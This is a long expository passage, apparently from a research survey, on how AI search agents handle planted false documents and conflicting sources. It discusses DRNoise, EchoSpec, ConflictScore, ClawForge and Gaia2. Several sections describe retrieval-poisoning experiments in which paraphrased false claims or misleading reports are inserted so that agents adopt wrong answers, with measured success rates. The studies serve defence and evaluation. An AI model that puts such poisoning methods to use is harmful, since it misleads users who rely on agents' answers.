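Nie and colleagues didn't measure these quantities across their tasks, but a later experiment measured something similar. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added as many as eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. A single copy overturned 29% to 48% of previously correct answers, depending on the agent, and eight copies overturned 58% to 73%.

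With eight copies present, the small model Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the true passage for 20.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. It adopted the false claim in 30.8% of those cases and in 69.7% of the rest. Treating the true passage as the refutation gives

$$d = 0.799 \times 0.697 + 0.201 \times 0.308 \approx 0.62.$$

Finding the evidence was clearly a larger problem for this agent than using it. If the agent had perfectly used every true passage it found ($\delta_1 = 0$), its rate of false answers would have dropped only to about 56%. If it had always found the passage but used it no better than before ($r = 1$), the rate would have dropped to about 31%. The 31% figure is probably too low, because the questions on which the agent found the passage may have been easier.

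The extra copies seem to have worked mainly by crowding out the true passage. As the number of copies rose from one to eight, the share of questions for which Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the true passage fell from 52.6% to 20.1%. When it did retrieve that passage, eight copies misled it no more often than one did.

Agents also stop searching once they have something that looks like an answer, whether or not it is true. Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, made about 2.5 searches per question in the original collection, but 1.9 when Yang and colleagues added eight copies of a true or false claim. Its training may have encouraged this by rewarding correct answers in a collection without planted falsehoods. But Search-R1 adopted false claims only four or five percentage points more often than the model it was trained from, so most of its tendency to adopt them existed before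 that training.

In DRNoise, GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. The share of runs in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%, though all 100 runs with the false document still returned at least one true record. It had retrieved a complete chain in 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched to the false answer.

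But an incomplete chain doesn't prove that the agent lacked the evidence it needed. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly but retrieved a complete chain for only 45, so at least 36 correct answers came without one. For those answers, it may have combined parts of both chains, eliminated other candidates or guessed. The drop in complete chains therefore shows that the agent gathered less evidence, but we can't tell from it how often the agent had too little to answer the question.

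Nie and colleagues examined three of GPT-5.4's failures more closely, and these show both problems. In one, the agent had to find the code name of a material used in an experiment. Its two searches returned the same five documents, and none of their records ruled out the false answer. The agent then stopped searching and gave that answer.

In another run, the agent was looking for a branch office that met several conditions, including having its battery storage online. It retrieved a record showing that the battery at the Brookmere branch was under maintenance, but still answered Brookmere.

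In the third run, also a supplier question, the agent searched nine times, compared with five without the false document. By the seventh search it had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a shipment from Rook Machining due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late shipment's record again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. Nie and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each problem is.

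### How small chances of stopping add up

Suppose an agent has read the false document and needs $m$ further searches to complete a refutation. Before each one, there is a chance $s$ that it stops and accepts the false answer. It gets through all $m$ decisions with probability $(1-s)^m$, so the chance of a false answer is

$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping too early at each search ($s = 0.2$) and the refutation takes three searches ($m = 3$), it completes the refutation with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and gives the false answer 49% of the time. If the refutation takes ten searches, it gives the false answer 89% of the time. An agent that seldom stops too early at any one search can therefore still be wrong most of the time when a refutation takes many searches.

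This calculation is generous to the agent, because it assumes that every search makes progress and that the agent always uses a completed refutation. If each search makes progress only with probability $p$, the chance of a false answer with an unlimited number of searches rises to

$$1-\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^m.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and the same $s$ and $m$, the figure is about 70%. A larger search allowance wouldn't lower it, because the agent stops searching before it reaches the limit.

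Nie and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for any agent that stops at each point with probability at most $s$, makes progress with probability at least $p$ and never ignores a refutation. They also construct an agent that answers perfectly without the false document but errs at the rate given by the simpler formula when the document is present. A perfect score on accurate documents therefore guarantees very little about accuracy when one of them is false. They didn't estimate $s$, $p$ or $m$ for any real model, so the 49% isn't a prediction for GPT-5.4.

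### What made GPT-5.4 more or less vulnerable

Nie and colleagues then changed one part of the experiment at a time. All the results below are for GPT-5.4 with a false document present.

| Change | Correct answers out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two separate records | 64 | 21.0% |
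| False claim appears in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim appears in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
| A report with the true answer replaces one chain | 63 | 35.8% |
| Agent receives all the records and doesn't search | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction tells the agent to make sure that the documents it retrieved support its answer, and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. It may have helped so little because the ProcurementPulse review explicitly supports the wrong answer, Orison Fabrication. An agent could give that answer and still be following the first half of the instruction.

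The more successful instructions warn that a summary may state an answer directly, and tell the agent to follow the underlying records if the two conflict. This rule solves every task in the benchmark, so Nie and colleagues don't present the instructions as a defence. But the jump from 12 to 67 correct answers shows that GPT-5.4 could find and use the records in most cases once it was told what to distrust.

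GPT-5.4 was less likely to accept the false claim from an anonymous forum post than from a trade review, although the post's more hesitant wording may explain some of the difference. Changing the review to an official audit report made it no more persuasive, apparently because an ordinary business publication was already credible enough.

When GPT-5.4 was given all the records, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it. Even if all nine failures were among the 68 tasks on which it had switched answers while searching, it still solved at least 59 of them. So the model could usually reconcile the documents when it had them all. In this version it also didn't have to choose search terms, work from extracts or decide when to stop, and the result doesn't show which of these caused the most trouble.

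### Does the design exaggerate the problem?

In DRNoise, the agent always needs several steps to work out the true answer, while a document states the false one directly. This makes an agent that trusts direct statements look as bad as possible. One version tests how much this imbalance matters by adding a document that states the true answer. The agent could use a chain of records to decide between the two documents, but GPT-5.4 still adopted the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved. Much of the effect came from the imbalance, but a good part remained when both answers were equally easy to read.

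The standard test never includes a correct summary, so an agent that ignored every summary would get a perfect score, even though it would be frustrating to use in a company whose summaries are usually right. Yang and colleagues tested both true and false claims, changing only the answer in otherwise identical text. Eight copies of a true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight copies of a false one lowered it to 5–9%. Trusting direct statements therefore helps when most of them are true. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 1.0% in DRNoise was measured on a collection in which the only direct statement is false, so it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on an ordinary collection.

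A true document can also mislead an agent if it answers a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions so that their answers changed. They then found true evidence for the rewritten questions and added documents containing it to the search results for the original questions. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3, and it fell further when the evidence looked more like an answer. The agents evidently didn't check closely enough whether a statement answered the question they had been asked.

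One strength of DRNoise is that its companies are invented, so a model can't recall the answer from training. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) found that search agents correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia, even when every document they received was wrong. Correct answers to such questions can therefore come from memory rather than careful reading. Rousseau and colleagues also found that several agents built on open-weight models answered confidently when their sources had obvious signs of being untrustworthy.

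### Independent experiments

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of DRNoise, but similar experiments have produced similar results. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated thousands of linked articles about fictional topics and placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Human accuracy on a small sample of the questions fell only from 98% to 93%, so the false article didn't make the questions unanswerable.

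In this experiment, GPT-5 did about as much research with the false article (6.61 tool calls per question on average) as without it (6.45). The failure can therefore occur without the drop in searches that Nie and colleagues saw. An agent can also fail by doing its usual amount of research when the sources disagree and it needs to do more.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one misleading document to the search results of agents that write long reports. In 54.7% of cases, the report then presented as its own view a false conclusion that no report had contained before. In a version with several misleading documents, the rate was 40.5% when the agent found them at the start of its research and 85.5% when it found them just before writing, with no research left in which to find a refutation.

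The models in these agents could recognise the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all judged misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models then powered the agents that adopted the false conclusions. Su and Cardie similarly found that models seldom ask about ambiguities they can recognise when asked to look for them.

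In both DRNoise and the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, weak sources persuaded agents less than respectable ones, but official sources persuaded them little more than respectable ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that authority makes a false document more persuasive, though most of the difference they found was between obscure sources and the rest. The average rate of false conclusions was 46.2% with obscure sources, 57.7% with intermediate ones and 61.0% with highly authoritative ones. A verification prompt also helped only partly, lowering the rate from 60–76% to 37–57% in one of the two harnesses.

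Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of its reports when given one misleading document and in 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as local files while the product searched the real web, so it may have treated the files as material the user vouched for.

An agent can resist correction even when the false claim is its own. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) reminded models of their earlier wrong answers and then let them search. Putting a page with the right answer at the top of the results often didn't help, because the agents didn't open it. Giving them the decisive passage itself, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs. Evidently, an agent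 can fail separately at retrieving a refutation, reading it or acting on it.

### What is known about newer models

DRNoise covers only the five models in the main table. There appear to be no published DRNoise results for any Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

The closest evidence for a Claude model comes from a small study of Claude Opus 5, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026). Bronder asked the model for an item's colour code and showed it an unsupported record with a wrong code. The model could decline to answer, but it gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment four days later. In a separate run, the model also had a tool for checking the code. It used the tool every time and gave no wrong answers in 96 trials with a false record. That is encouraging, but one call to an obvious tool was enough to check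 the code, whereas an agent in DRNoise has to work out which records to look for and then combine them.

Commercial chatbots also did surprisingly well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. These narratives circulate publicly, so a search may well find an article debunking them, but nobody has written such an article about Orison Fabrication.

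Models released since July may do much better on DRNoise than the ones in the table. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, scores far higher than GPT-5.4 on HiL-Bench. But that improvement may not carry over to DRNoise, because noticing missing information that blocks the work is a different skill from doubting a document that seems to complete it.

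## What is the right response to each kind of conflict?

On DRNoise, trusting the underlying records over a summary that contradicts them works because each question has one right answer. But sources can also disagree when all of them are correct or when nobody knows the answer. In those cases, an agent makes its answer worse by picking one source over the others.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested Astute RAG, a method that groups documents that agree with each other and answers from the most reliable group. On FaithEval, where false documents contradict a single right answer, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 21% to 34%. On AmbigDocs, where documents describe different people or places with the same name and a full answer covers them all, it cut the same model's accuracy from 51.5% to 15%. Two other models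 lost only 1.4 and 7.4 points on AmbigDocs, but for all three models, the method that helped against false documents made the agent drop true answers.

### Five reasons why sources disagree

| Why the sources differ | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| One is out of date | Articles put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38 | Give the current figure, perhaps noting the older ones |
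| They describe different things with the same name | Michael Jordan was born in 1963 (the basketball player) or 1956 (the professor) | Give both answers and say which is which |
| Each has part of the answer | The biggest airport is King Fahd by area and Atlanta by passengers | Combine the parts without presenting them as a dispute |
| People or studies disagree | Sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Set out the positions neutrally |
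| One is wrong | A site says season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017, but it premiered on 4 April | Give the right answer and leave out the error |

This scheme comes largely from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which treats answers about namesakes as one form of compatible partial answers. It distinguishes these from real disputes by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Someone can accept that King Fahd is the largest airport by area and Atlanta the busiest, but not that fasting is both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

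The five kinds of conflict can look identical in a list of search results. A search for when Toyota "first came" returned extracts with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. In the *Prison Break* example, another source gives 30 May as the date of the season's last episode, so the wrong date is probably a mix-up. An agent that works out how an error arose has a better reason to reject it than one that only sees two conflicting dates.

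The two sales totals could differ for several of these reasons. If the sales department's €438,000 comes from an old draft, the agent should replace it. The figure might instead count orders rather than invoices, which the agent should explain, or contain a typing error, in which case the agent should discard it. The agent therefore has to find the cause before it can choose a response.

### How often models chose the fitting response

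To test this, Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with an average of about nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled the kind of conflict in each set of results, and a third reviewed the labels. They found no conflict for 161 questions, partial answers for 115, differing opinions or research findings for 115, outdated information for 62 and plain error for 5.

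With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in a way that suited the kind of conflict 59% to 68% of the time, according to a judge model that agreed with people on 89 of 100 answers. When a question had a single right answer, they included it 87% to 92% of the time. So the models often found the right answer but presented it badly, such as by describing an old count of visitors to the International Space Station as if it contradicted the current one.

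The next table shows how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning, handled each kind of conflict. In the middle column, the model first had to identify the kind of conflict on its own.

| Conflict | Ordinary prompt | Names the kind first | Told the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Partial answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or wrong source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
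| Differing opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Gemini could write a balanced account of a dispute, but it usually didn't unless something made it consider the kind of disagreement. Telling the model the kind helped much less when sources were outdated or wrong, because it still had to work out which source to believe. Identifying the kind was also difficult, and the best model was right on 65.3% of the questions.

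When Cattan and colleagues read 40 of Gemini's failures, they found that it often hedged on questions with a settled answer and took sides on contested ones. A general instruction to mention disagreements would therefore improve some answers and make others worse. The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle misinformation because it has only five such examples. The researchers attribute this small number to search engines keeping most misinformation out of their top results.

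These results are for 2025 models. Later research has kept the idea of judging a response by the kind of conflict. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), for example, gives its judge models a separate standard for each kind. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the format of the evidence matters too. It gave models both text and entries from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as short statements. Qwen3-8B answered 76.3% of the questions exactly right when the two agreed, 52.4% with conflicting text and 7.6% with conflicting graph entries. The model seems to have given more weight to a fact when it came as a database entry, though the format alone is a poor reason to do so.

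### Several kinds of conflict at once

A single search can return an outdated page, a page about someone else with the same name, and a page with an error. Wang and colleagues imitated this in RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, each about a different person or thing with the same name, and one to three documents support each answer. The researchers also added up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant ones per question. In the Michael Jordan example, a good answer includes 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998, which comes from an altered document.

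A response passes only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 32.6%. Wang and colleagues also gave each document to a separate copy of the model, had the copies debate for up to three rounds, and then used another copy to combine their answers. This prevents an answer with more supporting documents from causing the model to overlook a rarer one at the start, but it raised Llama's score only to 34.4%. Qwen2.5 72B gained more, going from 20.6% to 26.4%.

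The number of documents supporting each answer affected the results even when every document was true. In a version with two valid answers, the ordinary prompt did worse as more documents supported the second answer and only one supported the first. The models tended to give the answer with more support and omit the other, although three pages about the basketball player are not evidence about when the professor was born.

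### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

An answer can cite a source for every sentence and still hide a disagreement, because ordinary citation checks pass a claim if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that looks for this. A model splits the answer into $n$ separate claims and compares each with every document. For claim $i$, let $D_i^+$ be the documents that support at least part of it and $D_i^-$ the ones that contradict it. The measure has two versions:

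$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of claims with both } D_i^+ \text{ and } D_i^- \text{ non-empty}}{n}, \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, and CS-R is the average share of relevant documents that contradict a claim. Lower is better for both. If the agent writes "third-quarter sales were €412,000", one spreadsheet supports the claim and the other contradicts it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5. If it writes "finance reports €412,000 and the sales department €438,000" and the model treats this as one claim, each spreadsheet supports part of it, so both scores are 0.

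The researchers checked the conflict-detection step against existing labels for 2,293 claims. Of the conflicts the model reported, 98% were also labelled as conflicts, and it found 90% of all labelled conflicts, for an F1 score of 0.939. People inspected 50 of the disagreements between the model and the labels and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels, so the method may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest. But many of the labels are based on how researchers had altered the documents, not on a person's reading, and the check covers only single claims, so it doesn't show that readers would agree with the score for a whole answer.

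The CS-C measure can penalise a good answer. Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 reports each on contested topics, and about half the claims had evidence on both sides. Telling the models to acknowledge disagreement barely changed that share, and detailed rules about naming sources raised Qwen3-32B's CS-C from 0.54 to 0.56. The researchers suspect that a passage such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" gets split into two one-sided claims, each of which counts against the report.

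ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable. If the documents include an old article with a lower count, an agent that correctly gives the latest number of known exoplanets scores as badly as one that ignores half of a real debate. The measure therefore suits contested questions much better than questions where a source is outdated or false.

Conflicts in a model's own answers can still be useful as a warning. When Liu and colleagues showed models these conflicts on multiple-choice questions and let them answer again, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. A prompt that only asked the model to attend to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. Answering again sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several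 documents said that chewing was illegal too.

### When several sources are really one

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a source is $r$ times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. Then $n$ independent sources making the claim multiply the odds in its favour by $r^n$. If $r$ is 3 for a blog and 20 for an official register, three independent blogs multiply the odds by 27 and outweigh a register that contradicts them. If two of the blogs copied the third, the factor is only 3 and the register easily outweighs them, but an agent that counts pages can't distinguish this case from the first.

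Copied evidence is common in practice. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao. In 33.2% of them, the supporting citations led to several web addresses but only one original source, which made those answers look better supported than they were. All 256 answers had passed Tencent's check for correctness, so the copying hadn't led to wrong answers here.

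Zhao and colleagues turned this into a sequence of checks, which they also use to train reward models. The checks cover whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether several sources support it, whether those sources are independent and whether the answer recognises any conflict. If there is a conflict, the answer must also attribute each view to its source and weigh the sources by authority, date and internal consistency.

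Repetition can sway models even when it visibly adds nothing new. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, company or place, and named a source for each table. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured the user over the government agency, although the second table was an exact copy from the same account.

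In another version, two different users vouched for a single table. The second user added real but modest support, yet the models still mostly preferred the government agency. So the repeated text, rather than the number of people vouching for it, had changed their preference. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

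These results seem to go further than those in *EchoSpec*, where extra copies of a false claim did harm mainly by crowding the true passage out of the search results. Here the models were given both sides. However, they had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. A current agent with time to compare the tables may well notice the duplicate.

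### Judging a source's authority

If the number of sources is a poor guide, an agent can consider how authoritative they are. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five small and medium-sized open-weight models could rank websites by authority, using PageRank as the correct ranking. PageRank rates a site highly if other highly rated sites link to it. The models did fairly well from the web addresses alone. When Qwen3-32B scored a list of sites together, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with PageRank, where 1 would be a perfect match.

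Adding text from the sites lowered this figure to 0.63, and lowered the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 0.67 to 0.29. Fluent writing evidently made the models give less weight to who had published it. The text did help them compare two sites of nearly equal rank, but an agent should probably assess the publisher before it reads the argument.

The researchers then tested whether such judgements lead to better answers. They wrote 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs and collected ten web pages for each from a mix of high-ranked and low-ranked sites. Qwen3-32B answered 55% of the questions correctly with all ten pages and 70% with only the page from the site it considered most authoritative. All five models improved. Keeping the most relevant pages instead often lowered accuracy, probably because a page that answers the question directly can still be wrong.

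PageRank measures prominence, though, which is only a rough proxy for expertise. A specialist's blog can be a better source on its topic than a large news site, and some official sites have few incoming links. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources holds in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a newspaper would normally outrank an individual. PageRank doesn't help inside a company. Finance's spreadsheet is the better source for invoiced sales because finance keeps the invoices, but the sales department may know better how many orders came in.

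### Records that are already wrong

An agent that writes an answer can mention a doubtful source and let the reader judge it, but an agent that works in a shared calendar or task list has to decide whether to keep, correct or delete a doubtful entry. Its choice affects everyone who uses the calendar or list.

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 362 tasks in simulated workspaces that already contain unfinished, outdated or contradictory records. A program checks the final state of the workspace, and a task counts as solved only if every check passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 45.3% of the tasks, the most of the seven models tested. The table shows results for four of the models on four kinds of task.

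| What the agent must do | o3 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave finished work alone | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Add only what is missing | 50.0% | 53.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Decide between sources that point to different actions | 25.6% | 40.7% | 39.5% | 37.2% |
| Repair or replace wrong records | 33.7% | 12.0% | 17.4% | 29.3% |

The hardest tasks required the agent to replace a record. In one, the user says that something in the preparations for a Seattle release was set up wrongly and asks the agent to replace the outdated next step. The agent has to retire the old task, create the right one and add a matching meeting to the calendar. Lai and colleagues report that success on such tasks stayed below 17% for every model, though they also give 17.4% for the best one, and several models never succeeded. Typically, an agent removed the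 old task and stopped, or created the new one without removing the old, leaving colleagues with a plan that was wrong or contradicted itself.

Many of these failures were near misses. Across repair tasks, o3 passed 33.7% outright but earned 68% of the available partial credit. The Seattle request also doesn't specify the correct next step, so some agents may have failed because the request was unclear, not because they mishandled the old record.

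In other tasks the existing records are right and the agent has to resume interrupted work. In one example, the next step and the meeting for a release in New York are in place, and only a file and an email are missing. Success on these tasks ranged from 17% for Kimi K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the agent looked at the workspace before changing it. Agents that didn't look created a duplicate task and meeting.

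### Guidance that doesn't fit the situation

Agents often work from a manual or a record of how somebody did the task before. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this guidance is flawed. In its benchmark, MIRAGE, the goal is always clear and achievable, but the guidance may omit steps, contain errors, be vague, or be out of date because the environment has changed. The table compares the success rates of people and an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, in three simulated settings, with the people's rate first in each cell.

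| Guidance | Navigation | Cooking | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% / 85% | 89% / 98% | 61% / 70% |
| Steps missing | not tested | 78% / 96% | 67% / 48% |
| Contains errors | 72% / 72% | not tested | 44% / 12% |
| No longer fits | 78% / 65% | 100% / 91% | 78% / 42% |
| Vague | not tested | 100% / 94% | 83% / 52% |
| None | 44% / 30% | not tested | 33% / 16% |

In the game, the agent beat the people when the guidance was correct and did much worse than they did when it wasn't. It did slightly worse with erroneous guidance than with none. Only five people took part, too few to give reliable percentages or to conclude from the last column that people play better with a vague manual. But the agent's drop from 70% to 12% is too large to dismiss.

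When guidance is outdated, an agent should keep the goal, trust what it can see and drop the step that no longer works. In one failure, the agent was supposed to harvest corn at the farm, according to the guide, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent then found corn in the shop and decided not to buy it, because the corn was supposed to come from the farm. It had noticed the problem and found a solution, but it treated a suggestion about where to find corn as part of the goal.

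Warning agents that their guidance might be flawed helped only in some cases. In cooking tasks, the warning raised success from 48% to 60% when ingredients had gone missing from storage, but lowered it from 65% to 58% when the guidance was correct, because the agent second-guessed it. In navigation tasks, the warning didn't help agents whose guide gave the wrong number of steps. Fu and colleagues also removed steps from guides to tasks on a Reddit-like website. With half the steps gone, GPT-4o sometimes did worse than with no guide, so an agent that notices several gaps in a guide might do better to make its own plan.

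### Corrections and unclear replies midway

Information can also change while the agent is working. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 24 tasks, such as rebooking a train journey or checking invoices. Each model did every task once with the final information from the start and once with an older version that was explicitly corrected when the model first used it. When information is corrected, the agent should adopt the correction and redo whatever depended on the old version.

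In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded without the correction but failed with it, and in 20 the reverse happened. Some of the changes in each direction must be due to chance, so the net loss of 32 successes, about 9 percentage points, is a better estimate of the harm than the 52. This loss is small compared with the effect of a false document in DRNoise, perhaps because the correction is explicitly presented as a correction and leaves no doubt about which version is current.

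The agents did much worse when they had to find out what was true. In 12 of the tasks, the first attempt to change something, such as making a booking, returned an unclear reply. In one version of these tasks the change had gone through, and the agents completed 37%, close to the 39% they completed with ordinary replies. In the other version it hadn't, and they completed only 8%. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agent did not manage to check what had happened or to retry the change.

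Most agents evidently carried on as if the change had worked. If the email tool returns "request timed out" when an agent sends the sales report, the agent should check the sent folder. Assuming success may leave the regional heads without a report, and resending it without checking may give them two. This is the only kind of conflict where the right response is hardly debatable, because checking the current state once usually shows whether the action worked.

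### Choosing, presenting both or asking

Researchers disagree more about conflicts that no quick check can settle. Many benchmarks accept only one answer, which the agent has to find, for example by preferring the newest source. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) argues that some conflicts can't be resolved from the available evidence, and tests agents on conflicts designed to be unresolvable, where an agent that picks any answer is guessing.

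Many models tend to pick an answer even when the evidence conflicts and they have the option to decline. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to questions with two conflicting tables and no named sources. Only one of the 13 models gave that option more than half the probability, and eight gave it less than 10%.

For partial answers, Cattan and colleagues expect the model to combine the sources, while DiscoBench is designed so that the agent does best by asking which reading the user meant. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge the alternative and say they chose a combined response because they wanted one approach for all their kinds of conflict. Which is better depends largely on how many answers there are and what the user will do with them. If a question could refer to two Michael Jordans, the agent can describe both in one sentence, which takes less of the user's time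 than a question. It can't do that for thirty people called John Smith, and if the user wants a contract sent to one of them, the agent has to find the right one or ask.

The right response also depends on who can settle the conflict. The manager can say whether "sales" means invoices or orders, so asking is worthwhile. If two medical studies disagree, the manager probably doesn't know which is right, and asking would only pass the problem on. The agent should present both studies and say which has the stronger evidence, if either does.

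The harder disagreement is over whether to mention a source that the agent has rejected. By Cattan and colleagues' standard, an answer should leave out false information, and a reader who wants a release date gains nothing from hearing about a wrong one. ConflictScore counts the same answer as overconfident. Leaving the error out seems right when little depends on it and the agent has good grounds for rejecting it. But the manager would want to know about the €438,000 even if it was a typing error, because the regional heads may have already seen that figure and will ask why the report differs.

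## What do scores by category show that a total score hides?

Suppose the wholesaler tests two agents on 100 office tasks. In 40 of them the request is clear, in 30 it lacks a detail that only the manager knows, and in 30 the files contradict each other. The table shows how many tasks each agent solves.

| | Clear request (40) | Detail missing (30) | Files in conflict (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
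| Agent A | 36 | 24 | 6 | 66% |
| Agent B | 36 | 6 | 24 | 66% |

The totals are equal, but the agents need different fixes. Agent A asks the manager when it should, then copies figures from the wrong file. Agent B compares the files carefully but guesses who "the team" is. Training Agent A to ask more questions would not help it much.

As with LHAW's scores, the total also depends on the mix of tasks. If $w_c$ is the share of tasks in category $c$ and $s_c$ is the agent's score there, the total is

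$$S = \sum_c w_c\, s_c.$$

If 60% of the wholesaler's real requests are clear, 30% lack a detail and 10% involve conflicting files, Agent A will succeed on 80% of them and Agent B on 68%. Readers can redo this calculation for their own work with the category scores, but not with the 66% total alone.

### Equal totals in Gaia2

Real agents form such pairs too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, calendars and taxis. Annotators wrote 800 of these, 160 for each of five capabilities. Execution scenarios need a series of changes, and search scenarios need a series of lookups. In adaptability scenarios, something changes partway through, as when a friend proposes a different meeting time. Time scenarios have deadlines within five minutes, and ambiguity scenarios have a faulty or unclear request. Two further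 sets of 160 reuse existing scenarios. One adds tool errors and irrelevant events (noise), and the other puts a separate agent in charge of each app (Agent2Agent). A program marks a run as passed if the agent's changes match a reference solution.

| Split | GPT-5, low effort | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 52.7% | 57.9% | 69.2% |
| Search | 64.2% | 59.8% | 79.6% |
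| Ambiguity | 39.6% | 24.2% | 51.9% |
| Adaptability | 30.2% | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| Time | 2.3% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 28.3% | 27.7% | 35.4% |
| Agent2Agent | 24.6% | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| **Overall** | 34.6% | 34.8% | 42.1% |

GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by 0.2 points overall but by 15.4 points on ambiguity. Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking both score 15.7% overall, but Grok-4 solved 57.5% of the search scenarios and 8.8% of the execution scenarios, while Qwen solved 36.2% and 28.1%. All four models are from 2025, so their scores illustrate the method better than they describe current agents.

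The ambiguity split contains requests that are impossible (buying an item that is out of stock), requests that lack something essential (a taxi with no pickup point), contradictory requests, and requests with several valid answers. In one scenario, the user wants a yoga session at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days and asks to hear about any conflicts. The agent should do the unambiguous part and report the problem. Froger and colleagues had annotators include an instruction to report such problems in the requests, because users differ in how often they want to be asked. The agent gets no reply to its report. The split therefore measures whether an agent notices a problem when told to look for one, not whether it would ask unprompted or use the answer well.

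Comparing two agents on the same split is fairly reliable because both attempted the same scenarios, but comparing one agent's scores across splits is much less reliable. GPT-5 at high effort scored 17 points lower on ambiguity than on execution, but the scenarios in those splits also differ in length, apps and the number of changes required, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

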